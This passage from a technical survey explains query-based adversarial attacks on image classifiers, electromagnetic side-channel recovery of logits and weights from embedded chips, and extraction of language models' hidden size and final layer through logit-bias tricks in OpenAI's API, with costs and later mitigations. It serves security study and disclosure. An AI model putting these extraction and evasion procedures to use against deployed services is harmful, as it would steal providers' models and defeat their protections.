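Cloud Vision is closest to the second row. At 1,800 requests per minute, 49,624 queries take 28 minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours. Money is also a limit. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries from Clarifai, another image service. At that price, the attack in the last row would cost about $6,500 per picture.

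Later score-based attacks mostly do without a gradient estimate. The method in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) adds or subtracts one randomly chosen pattern at a time and takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The paper also tests it on Cloud Vision. Square Attack, now a common benchmark, adds random coloured squares and keeps each one that lowers the attack's loss. For untargeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports that Square Attack averages about 197 queries and fails 0.3% of the time. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that a few dozen queries are enough. Some images take many more. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) gives an average of 2,779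 queries, apparently for the hardest 5%.

### When the service returns only a label

A label gives an attacker much less information than a score. Small changes to a picture far from the decision boundary don't change its label, so the measured slope is zero in every direction. In their label-only test, Ilyas and colleagues made their own score by adding random noise to a picture 50 times and measuring how often the target label remained. Each score took 50 queries, which largely explains the 2.7 million queries.

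*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) takes a different approach, the Boundary Attack. It starts from a picture the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and gradually moves it towards the original. At each step, the attacker moves the picture in a random direction that keeps its distance to the original the same, then moves it slightly closer. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new picture. Otherwise, the attacker goes back and tries another direction. This process follows the model's decision boundary and ends at a picture very close to the original.

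The Boundary Attack's changes were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but the attack needed about 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50 before it stopped improving. An attacker can stop earlier; in one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, a person would clearly see a cat in the picture, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

HopSkipJump, the method of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, makes use of the failed steps that the Boundary Attack throws away. It repeats three operations:

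1. Find a point on the decision boundary by binary search between the current wrong-label picture and the original.
2. Estimate which way the boundary faces. The attacker adds B small random patterns u to the boundary picture x, each scaled by a small number δ, and computes (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu)·u. Here φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right.
3. Step in that direction, further into the wrong-label region, halving the step until the label is wrong. The next binary search then ends closer to the original.

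The second operation resembles NES with the score reduced to a plus or a minus. It works only near the boundary, where the noisy copies land on both sides. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original in the untargeted attack. The figures in brackets give the equivalent average change per pixel value, in 8-bit brightness levels.

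| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 (24 levels) | 9.75 (6.4 levels) |
| 5,000 | 31.95 (21 levels) | 2.30 (1.5 levels) |
| 20,000 | 2.71 (1.8 levels) | 0.84 (0.6 levels) |

HopSkipJump reportedly matched white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the white-box attacks in that comparison were targeted, which is harder. When HopSkipJump was also targeted, it performed worse than they did even with 25,000 queries.

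Label-only attacks still need far more queries than score-based ones: thousands rather than dozens, according to *Random Logit Scaling*. Researchers still study them because many systems return no scores. *GuidedRay* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who sees only the top label and has at least one picture of the target class. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods, and one version of its attack also uses information from other models that the attacker can inspect.

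### Training a substitute model

An attacker can also use the queries to build their own model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier on data they uploaded and returned only labels. Acting as an attacker without that data, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and asked MetaMind to label them. They trained a small network, the substitute, on the answers. Then they used the substitute's gradients to shift a copy of each picture in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, and sent the new pictures to MetaMind for labels. Each round doubled the number of pictures, which reached 6,400 after six rounds.

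The substitute was a poor copy, labelling only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with the 94.97% MetaMind had measured for its own model. Even so, when the researchers ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute, MetaMind's model mislabelled 78.72% of the resulting pictures. A second substitute, which started from 150 standard test digits, raised this to 84.24%. The changes were large, up to 0.3 per pixel value, though people could still read the digits. The substitute only has to match the target's decision boundaries closely enough for its adversarial examples to transfer.

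Here the attacker queries the service only to build the substitute, which can then produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 800 queries were enough to make an Amazon model misclassify 96.19% of altered inputs and a Google model 88.94%. The Google model came from a service that trained on the customer's own data, and was a much easier target than Cloud Vision.

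Transfer is unreliable for targeted attacks. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, examples made on a substitute model were given the chosen label at most 11.5% of the time, while those made with ZOO were given it at least 96.8% of the time. Attackers who use public models as substitutes, as with the portrait altered with CLIP, send the target no queries until the picture is ready.

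### What the attacker learns about the model

A full gradient gives the attacker 150,528 numbers that the service never returned, but they reveal very little about how the provider built the model. Together they give the slope of the model's function at one picture, which describes how the model behaves near that picture. Any other network that computed the same function would have the same slope there, whatever its layers and weights. For a deep network, a great many sets of weights fit the same slope.

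With a linear classifier the attacker learns much more, because its slopes are its weights. Suppose a service returns the raw score of the earlier example classifier, which has 10,000 pixels and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If a pixel's weight is +0.01, raising it by 0.1 from its original value and then lowering it by 0.1 from that value gives two scores that differ by 0.002. Dividing by 0.2, the difference between the two pixel values, gives the weight of 0.01. After 20,000 queries, two per pixel, the attacker has every weight and has therefore extracted the model.

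Neither case involves a side channel, because the attacker recorded no trace T. The attacker learned about the weights only from the documented output, which revealed a little about the deep network's weights and everything about the linear one's. The skiing attack used only the confidence scores that Cloud Vision included in every reply. To prevent it, Google would have to change what the service returns, limit the queries or make the model more robust. Shielding the hardware or evening out response times would not stop it.

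### Whether reading scores counts as black-box

NIST's taxonomy counts both score-based and label-only attacks as black-box, and so do Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still calls a classifier black-box when the attacker can read its score for every class. Coqueret and colleagues, writing in 2023 about models on embedded devices, object that assuming access to the logits breaks the traditional black-box assumption.

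Some researchers assume that a black-box attacker can see a model's probabilities but not its logits. The 2017 preprint by Ilyas and colleagues defines black-box access as excluding "gradients, logits, and other network internals" but including the probability of each class. ZOO's designers also treated logits as internal, so they rewrote a white-box attack to use the logarithms of the probabilities.

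This line is thinner than it looks. A classifier normally turns logits z into probabilities p by the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and it follows that

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

If a service returns probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the logit for "cat" is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Anyone with all the unrounded probabilities can therefore work out every logit except for a constant added to all of them, which affects neither the label nor this kind of attack. ZOO's rewritten loss equals the original. The distinction between logits and probabilities matters more when a service rounds its probabilities or returns only a few, and logits could not be calculated from Cloud Vision's scores at all.

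The distinction between scores and labels matters more, as the query counts show. Papernot and colleagues gave their attacker only labels, arguing that real attackers get labels more often than scores and that labels carry less information about the model. Brendel and colleagues avoided the argument by naming attacks after the information they use: gradient-based, score-based or decision-based. In their test on Clarifai, the service returned scores, but the attack was given only labels. Describing the test only as "black-box" would leave out both facts.

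Much of the disagreement comes from each side having different systems in mind. NIST's usage is reasonable for a cloud service that returns scores, because an attacker who reads them is using the interface as intended. Coqueret and colleagues have the better case for a device that returns only a label. Its scores are intermediate values inside the chip, so anyone describing an attack that relies on them has to explain how the attacker got them, for instance by physical measurement.

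## Reading a microcontroller's hidden scores with an electromagnetic probe

ZOO and other score-based attacks need the model's scores, which some devices keep inside the chip. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Coqueret, Sentieys and two co-authors recovered the scores by holding an electromagnetic probe near the chip while it classified a picture. They then fed the scores to ZOO to make adversarial examples.

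The researchers attacked an STM32-F767 board with an ARM Cortex-M7 microcontroller, a small processor for embedded devices, running at 216 MHz. The board ran a handwritten-digit classifier, trained on MNIST, that computed ten logits, one per digit. To save memory, the researchers rounded the network's inputs, weights and intermediate values to 8 bits, so each logit was one of 256 whole numbers.

### Why the softmax code leaks

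A chip's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it handles. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard models of this effect. In the Hamming weight model, the signal rises with the number of 1s in a value's binary form, so the logits 63 (00111111) and 64 (01000000) produce quite different signals. In the Hamming distance model, the signal rises with the number of bits that flip when one value overwrites another.

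The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, has to read every logit. The board used NNOM, an open-source library for running neural networks on microcontrollers. NNOM's version of softmax starts by finding the largest logit:

1. Set a running maximum to −257, which is lower than any 8-bit number.
2. Load the next logit from memory into a register, a small store inside the processor.
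3. Load the running maximum into another register and compare the two.
4. If the logit is larger, make it the new running maximum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no logits remain.

Each logit can leak when the processor loads it in step 2. A logit that becomes the running maximum can leak again in step 3, until a larger one replaces it. The code's output is correct, so a programmer checking it would find no bug. Coqueret and Sentieys expect other libraries to leak in the same way, since their softmax code must also handle the logits. However, they tested only NNOM, without compiler optimisations.

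Counting the 1s in a logit would not identify it, because an 8-bit number has only nine possible counts, and 70 of the 256 values contain exactly four 1s. But a trace covers several instructions, including one that extends the logit to 32 bits and another that compares it with the running maximum, and each may leak different information. Noise is a bigger obstacle. Even at the best moment in the trace, the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.23 for the first logit and only 0.015 for the seventh and eighth.

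### Profiling a copy of the device

Coqueret and Sentieys used a profiled attack, in which the attacker learns how a device leaks by studying an identical one. The attacker runs a network on the copy, records a trace of each softmax computation and notes the true logits, then fits a statistical model that estimates from a trace how likely each of a logit's 256 possible values is. The researchers recorded 1.9 million profiling traces of 31,000 samples each. They kept only the samples where the signal stood out enough from the noise, which left between 774 and 8,840, depending on the logit.

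A trained classifier is a poor source of profiling data because it produces one high logit and keeps the rest low, so high values are rare. The researchers therefore changed NNOM's source code on the copy so that all input values to the softmax function were equally common. An attacker could not make this change on the target, but only needs it on the copy, where the profiling is done.

In the attack phase, the attacker sends the same picture to the target several times and records a trace each time, so the logits stay the same while the noise varies. For each possible value of a logit, the attacker adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the attacker's model assigns to the traces, then picks the value with the highest total. If each trace favours the true value over the next most likely value by odds of 3 to 2, the combined odds after five traces are 3⁵ to 2⁵, or about 7.6 to 1.

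The researchers compared three kinds of statistical model, using the same profiling traces and ten independent attacks.

| Model of the leak | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Template attack | Fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the traces for each value | About 66% average success after 11 traces; never recovered the tenth logit |
| Multinomial logistic regression | Weights the samples in a trace to score each value | About 80% average success after 10 traces; poor on the fifth logit |
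| Neural network with three hidden layers | Learns its own non-linear combinations of samples | All ten logits within 5 traces |

The template attack depends on the Gaussian assumption, which may not hold for real traces. The neural network can learn other patterns, though it is harder to interpret. It succeeded in all ten attacks, but that would not be surprising even if its true success rate were 80%. Occasional errors could matter, since ZOO works from small differences between scores. Coqueret and Sentieys left the effect of a wrong logit on the final attack to future work.

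### Turning the logits into adversarial examples

For each altered picture, the attacker measures the logits with the probe, converts them to probabilities with the softmax formula, and gives these to ZOO, which computes the next change. The attack is harder because the device rounds its inputs to 8 bits, which may erase a small change to a pixel.

Coqueret and Sentieys compared this attack with one that used a substitute model. They gave the substitute the target's architecture and trained it on 10% of the MNIST training images, labeled by the target. They then made adversarial examples on the substitute and tried them on the board.

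| | Recovered logits with ZOO | Substitute network |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the target | 100% | 56.61% |
| Average distortion (L2) | 7.54 | 5.80 |
| Requests | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

ZOO reaches 100% because it works on the target itself and keeps altering a picture until the target gets it wrong. The researchers note that ZOO sometimes fails to finish within 10,000 rounds, and the 100% appears to leave those attempts out. The 56.61% instead measures how often examples made on the substitute network also fool the target.

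The probe's examples were also more visible than the substitute's, with an L2 distortion of 7.54 compared with 5.80. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these distortions equal changes of about 0.27 and 0.21 to every one of an MNIST picture's 784 pixels. Both are close to the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST, which left the digits readable. Coqueret and Sentieys suggest that the 8-bit inputs forced these large changes.

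The request counts are hard to compare. The 1.9 million matches the number of profiling traces, which the attacker collects on their own board without contacting the target, while the substitute's 6,000 requests went to the target. The same profile should work against other networks that run NNOM on the same type of board, but an attacker would need a new substitute for each network.

The number of traces from the target is a better measure of what an attack costs. If reading the logits takes n traces and ZOO runs for at most m rounds, the worst case is

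n × m = 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 traces

for one adversarial example. This calculation allows only one altered picture per round, but ZOO needs two for each slope it measures. Measuring a single pixel value per round would therefore take up to 100,000 traces. Measuring 128 values per round, as ZOO did on ImageNet, would take up to 12.8 million.

The researchers recorded only 1,000 traces for the attack phase, enough for 200 pictures at five traces each, while a full run of ZOO needs the scores of at least 10,000 pictures. The published data therefore show that each half of the attack works, but give weaker evidence that anyone has run the whole attack using only measured logits.

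### The measurement and the altered image

The measurement is the side-channel attack. In the criterion's notation, the secret S is the set of ten logits for a picture X, the documented output Y is the label, and T is the electromagnetic trace. The label can reveal at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits about the logits, while ten 8-bit logits can hold up to 80 bits, and the attacker gets the rest from the trace. The picture may be an ordinary digit that the board classifies correctly, so the attack can leak a secret without any adversarial example.

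The altered digit at the end is the adversarial example. It works without the probe and would fool any other device that runs the same network. Shielding the chip would make the logits harder to measure, but the board would still misread a digit the attacker had already altered. Adversarial training might correct the misreading, but the softmax code would still leak.

### How black-box the attack is

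Coqueret and Sentieys call their setting a "real black box scenario" because the attacker has no access to the logits. The description is fair for the neural network, since the attacker doesn't need to know its weights, architecture or training data, or even the label.

The attacker needs a good deal of access to the rest of the system and knowledge about it. They must get close enough to the target to place a probe, obtain an identical board, and know which software library the target uses so that they can modify it on the copy. The paper gives members of the hardware design team and insiders at a company that hosts the device as examples of possible attackers. This is a grey-box attack because the attacker knows which library runs the model, and that software is part of the system's internals.

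The researchers also added a trigger around the softmax function, a signal that marked when the oscilloscope should record. A real target would not provide one, but they argue that an attacker could find the softmax function without it because the function is easy to recognise in the emissions. Later work makes this plausible. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used a detector that started recording when it recognised patterns in a Google chip's emissions. But an attacker using such a detector might align the traces less accurately and so need more of them, and the 2023 experiment did not measure how many more.

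The most important missing comparison is with label-only attacks, which Coqueret and Sentieys left to future work. A label-only attacker needs neither a probe nor a copy of the board. HopSkipJump, one such attack, made very small changes to ImageNet pictures with 20,000 queries, fewer than the 50,000 traces allowed here, although the networks and pictures were different. The probe's advantage is clearest when a device acts on its classifications without showing them, because a label-only attacker then has no labels to use.

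### Physical attacks that recover the model itself

The logits change with every picture, whereas most physical attacks on neural networks target the architecture and weights, which stay the same. Batina and colleagues described one of the first such attacks in *CSI NN* (2019). They extracted weights from electromagnetic measurements using correlation analysis, a method from cryptography.

The method works because a processor can't add up all of a neuron's inputs at once. It multiplies one input by its weight, or a few inputs by theirs, adds the result to a running total and moves on. Horvath and colleagues write the total after j inputs as

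sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

If the attacker knows the inputs and the previous total, the only unknown is the weight wⱼ. The attacker predicts the signal each possible weight would produce and checks which prediction best matches the measurements.

Suppose the running total starts at zero for each input, the true weight is 3, and the attacker sends inputs of 1, 3 and 5. The totals are 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four 1s in binary. A wrong guess of 5 would give totals of 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three 1s. If the chip follows the Hamming weight model and there is no noise, the measured signal has a correlation of 1 with the correct prediction and 0 with the wrong one. Real traces are so noisy that attackers need thousands or millions of them.

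Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack*, used a much simpler measurement. They recorded a Raspberry Pi's voltage and current 400 times a second and calculated the average, median and standard deviation of its power draw. Different architectures perform different numbers of operations, so their power draw differs. A classifier trained on these figures could identify which of several known networks the device was running and estimate what share of the network's weights were zero. They aimed to turn a black-box attack into a grey-box one. If the device uses publicly available weights, identifying the network may also reveal its weights.

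Later researchers targeted faster and more complex chips. Horvath and colleagues attacked the graphics processors in two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip designed to run neural networks on small devices. The table shows what each attack recovered and the access it required.

| Attack | Device | What it recovered | What the attacker needed |
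|---|---|---|---|
| *CSI NN* | Two microcontrollers | Layers, neurons, activation functions and weights, but not biases | Physical access and known inputs |
| Xiang and colleagues | Raspberry Pi | Which known network was running and its share of zero weights, with 96.50% average accuracy | Power readings, and examples from each candidate network |
| Coqueret and Sentieys | Cortex-M7 microcontroller | Ten logits for each picture | Physical access, an identical board and the software library |
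| Horvath and colleagues | Two Nvidia Jetson computers | 9,564 parameters on one and 316 on the other | An opened device, an identical copy and the architecture |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | The full architecture, with 99.91% accuracy, but no weights | An opened device, the software environment and the ability to run other models on it |

Kurian and colleagues note in their survey of earlier attacks that *CSI NN*'s weight extraction failed on a 32-bit microcontroller, a limit the table leaves out.

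Extracting weights from larger chips still takes a lot of time and computation. On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues spent ten days collecting traces and needed up to 20 million. Each 16-bit weight then took six minutes to calculate. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, though an attacker could divide the work among many. They recovered parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters. They judged that extracting the whole model was beyond their own computing resources, but not those of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

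Kurian and colleagues worked through the Edge TPU's network one layer at a time. According to *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, a press release from their university, NC State, they compared the first layer's emissions with 5,000 known signatures and picked the closest match. They used that match to choose which 5,000 signatures to try for the second layer, and so on. In the release, Kurian describes the result as effectively a copy of the model. But the 99.91% figure refers to the architecture, and someone who wanted a working copy would still have to extract the weights or train new ones. The researchers reported the vulnerability to Google.

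Other physical attacks look for users' data or target language models. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues use the Edge TPU's emissions to recover its inputs, which on such devices can include medical images. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a profiled attack on the layer that computes a language model's logits. The target is similar to Coqueret and Sentieys's, but the aim is to recover the text of prompts and replies. *Kraken* (2026) considers an attacker who picks up a graphics processor's emissions from a distance, without opening the computer. The attacker already knows the public model a developer started from and only has to recover the comparatively few weights the developer added to adapt it.

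### Copying the network to attack it

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack by extracting the network through a side channel and then making adversarial examples on the copy. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues tried this in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), using the same type of board and a device that returned only labels. The attacker no longer needed to control an identical board, but was assumed to know the network's architecture.

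Their method uses the ReLU function, which outputs zero when a neuron's total is negative and the total itself when it is positive. The researchers sorted the emissions into two groups, for neurons that were on and neurons that were off, without needing to know at first which was which. They then used binary search to find inputs at which a neuron switched between on and off. At each such input the total is zero, which gives one equation for the neuron's weights.

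For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights w₁ and w₂, and a bias b. If it switches at the input (2, 0) and again at (0, 4), then 2w₁ + b = 0 and 4w₂ + b = 0, so w₁ is twice w₂. The attacker now knows the weights apart from a common factor. The factor's size doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can make up for it, and further comparisons between neurons determine its sign. Once the attacker has recovered all the neurons in a layer, they can calculate its output and start on the next layer.

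The copies agreed with the originals on 88.4% of test pictures for a shortened MobileNet, an image classifier, and 93.2% for a larger network with 1.7 million parameters. Adversarial examples made on the copies with PGD fooled the originals 98.62% and 97.48% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives overall rates of 95.8% and 96.7%. Most of the copying error came from the last layer, which has no ReLU. Recovering the logits with the 2023 attack could improve the copy of that layer, but the attacker would again need an identical board to profile.

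These results assume that the attacker can always tell whether a neuron is on or off. With real measurements, a reading from a single trace was correct 85.9% of the time. Finding one switching point takes about 40 consecutive readings, and the chance that all are correct is 0.859⁴⁰, or about 0.2%. Coqueret and colleagues calculate that a majority vote over 13 traces would raise the accuracy of each reading to 99.9%, and the chance of finding a correct switching point to about 96%. With perfect readings, the shortened MobileNet required about 400,000 queries, so 13 traces per query would bring the total to about 5.2 million traces. The larger network would require about 870 million.

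## Language model APIs whose documented outputs revealed internals

Coqueret and Sentieys needed a probe because their board did not output its logits. In early 2024, OpenAI's customers could work out a language model's logits from the ordinary replies of its API, the interface through which their programs send prompts and read replies. Two research teams, working independently and only through the API, showed that enough of these logits reveal how the model is built. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had not published.

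### Long vectors made from short ones

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector, and z contains one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix W is the model's final layer and has one row per token. The length of the hidden vector, h, is called the model's hidden size or width, and it is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192.

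Only the hidden vector changes from prompt to prompt, so every list of logits is a linear combination of the same h columns of W. The lists therefore all lie in a space of at most h dimensions, however long they are.

An example model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2. The table shows its matrix and the logits for three prompts, with each prompt's hidden vector in brackets.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 (1, 2) | Prompt 2 (3, 1) | Prompt 3 (−1, 3) |
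|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | (−2, 0) | −2 | −6 | 2 |
| hat | (0, −2) | −4 | −2 | −6 |

A customer who sees only the logits can test whether the third list equals a times the first plus b times the second. The "cat" and "dog" rows require a + 3b = −1 and 2a + b = 3, so a = 2 and b = −1. With those values, the formula gives 2, 2 and −6 for the other three logits, which matches the third list. All three matching would be very unlikely if the five logits could vary freely.

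Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists. The rank of a collection is the number of independent lists in it, and here it stops growing at 2, the hidden size. In general, the rank never exceeds the hidden size h. If the columns of W are independent, the rank reaches h once the customer has sent h prompts with independent hidden vectors.

The same lists also reveal most of W. Side by side, the first two form a matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (−2, −6) and (−4, −2). This matrix is W multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix, and it preserves the relations between tokens. For instance, the "fish" row is the sum of the "cat" and "dog" rows in both this matrix and W. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits alone, because a model with a different W and adjusted earlier layers could produce identical logits.

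Computers round logits, so in practice no list is an exact combination of the others. Both teams therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds independent directions in the data and measures how far the data spread along each. The spread is substantial for the first h directions and then falls almost to zero. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues saw the drop only after sending more than 2,048 prompts.

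Their estimates of the hidden dimension were within one of the true value for five of six open models, including 8,192 for the largest LLaMA model they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768. The model uses all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen contribute so little that they disappear at the model's normal precision.

### Recovering every logit from a short list

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. As with an image classifier, these differ from the logits by a constant that is the same for every token in a given prompt's output. For the first prompt in the table, the log-probabilities are about −2.41, −1.41, −0.41, −5.41 and −7.41, and their average is −3.41. Subtracting the average gives the exact logits, 1, 2, 3, −2 and −4, because each column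 of this W adds up to zero. With an ordinary W, the customer gets the logits minus their average, which is enough for the rank method.

To see more than five tokens, both teams used an optional setting called logit bias. It adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of tokens the customer chooses, up to 300 at a time. Developers use it to ban a word or encourage another. The attack goes as follows:

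1. Send a prompt without any bias and note the most likely token, R.
2. Send the prompt again with the same large bias B on four other tokens, so that the top five are those four and R.
3. For each of the four, subtract R's log-probability and then B from the token's log-probability. The result is how far its true logit lies above or below R's.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until the whole vocabulary is covered.

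Suppose the five-token model's API shows only the top two tokens. For the first prompt, "fish" has the highest logit, 3. A bias of 10 raises the logit of "hat" from −4 to 6, so the API returns "hat" and "fish", with the log-probability of "hat" 3 higher. Subtracting the bias of 10 from this difference gives −7, so without the bias "hat" is 7 below "fish".

At four tokens per query, covering a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden size h takes fewer queries, because slightly more than h tokens and h prompts are enough. For a hidden size of 2,048, the total is a little over 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or about a million queries.

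Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same query. The answers seemed to come from several slightly different sets of probabilities, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The gap between the top two unbiased tokens identified each set, so they could sort the replies before combining them. They calculated that four sets would raise the number of queries per prompt from 25,000 to about 133,000.

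### What the attacks recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues attacked five production models with OpenAI's permission and recovered each model's hidden size. OpenAI confirmed that all five were exactly right. The team published three of the sizes, because OpenAI had retired those models, and withheld the other two at OpenAI's request.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
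|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

The estimates are for layers the team chose not to extract, for security reasons. For ada and babbage, they aligned the extracted weights with the real ones using the best-fitting h-by-h matrix, then compared the two. The typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights in their tests on open models. They deleted the extracted data afterwards.

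The outputs of ada and babbage also revealed a smaller design choice, which is how the models rescale the hidden vector just before the final layer. Nearly all language models use one of two standard methods. One of them, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. Carlini and colleagues subtracted the average list of logits from every list and found that the last substantial singular value dropped, as expected if the models use LayerNorm.

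Finlayson and colleagues had no confirmation from OpenAI. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 lists from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true size to be 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted replies would inflate the estimate. About 500 corrupted replies would explain the difference.

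Their method worked on open models, but the step from the measured 4,600 to a hidden size of 4,096 is a guess. Hidden sizes need not be powers of two, since babbage-002 has 1,536 and two LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. A size of 4,608 would fit the measurement without assuming that any replies were corrupted. The inference that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token is weaker still, because it assumes both a hidden size of 4,096 and typical model proportions.

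Neither team came close to copying a whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract layers before the final one, because those layers are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the final layer, but considered the result important because no one had previously extracted precise weights from a deployed language model of this kind.

### What the providers changed

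OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI's customers could still use logit bias to steer the choice of token, but the bias no longer affected the log-probabilities in the reply. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to 3 March. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, it happened around 4 March 2024, and customers could now see the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five.

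The change blocked the four-token method because a biased token no longer appeared in the list with a usable score. A slower attack remains possible because the bias still affects which token the model returns. With random sampling switched off, the model returns the token with the highest biased logit. In the example, "hat" replaces "fish" once the bias on "hat" passes 7, and a customer can find that point by binary search without seeing any probabilities.

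Carlini and colleagues tested several versions of this attack on simulated APIs. The table compares two of them with the original attack.

| Method | What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four biased tokens and a reference | Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | Chosen token only | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Best search over many tokens at once | Chosen token only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

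The best search without probabilities takes about 15 times as many queries as the original attack. It can't be improved much, because each reply is one of about 300 biased tokens and so carries at most 8.2 bits. At that rate, recovering logits spread evenly over a range of 100 to 18 bits of precision takes at least about three queries per logit.

The extra cost was therefore OpenAI's main protection. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that this cost falls once someone has mapped the h-dimensional space. In the example, a customer who knows the first two lists and learns that a new one begins 4, 3 can calculate the rest as 7, −8 and −6. For a real model, a few thousand logits would determine all 100,000, and one customer could map the space and publish the result for everyone else.

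Removing logit bias would stop both attacks, but developers would lose a useful control. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or adding false dimensions to the final layer. They tested the second idea on GPT-2 Small and made its hidden size appear to be 1,024, with little effect on its predictions. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might prefer to keep the disclosure. Any change to the final layer moves the space its outputs occupy, so customers can use that space to detect an unannounced update or a provider passing off someone else's model as its own.

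### What was still possible in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's help pages still document logit bias, with the same range of −100 to 100. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to combine it with the top token's log-probability to calculate another token's. A customer finds the smallest bias that makes the other token rank first, then subtracts that bias from the top token's log-probability. The paper uses such values to reconstruct hidden prompts rather than the model's weights.

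Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tried to extract more of the final layer. The rescaling step before that layer puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, and multiplying by the layer's weight matrix W stretches the sphere into an ellipse with h dimensions. Fitting that ellipse reveals most of what the rank method leaves unknown about W.

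They fitted the ellipse for a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. Computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would take 64⁶, or about 69 billion, times as long. They consider this infeasible for production models with current methods, whereas the flat space that contains the ellipse remains easy to extract from an API like OpenAI's.

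*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes that the query had not asked about. As few as 100 examples were enough to train the predictor.

### An unintended inference or an unintended channel

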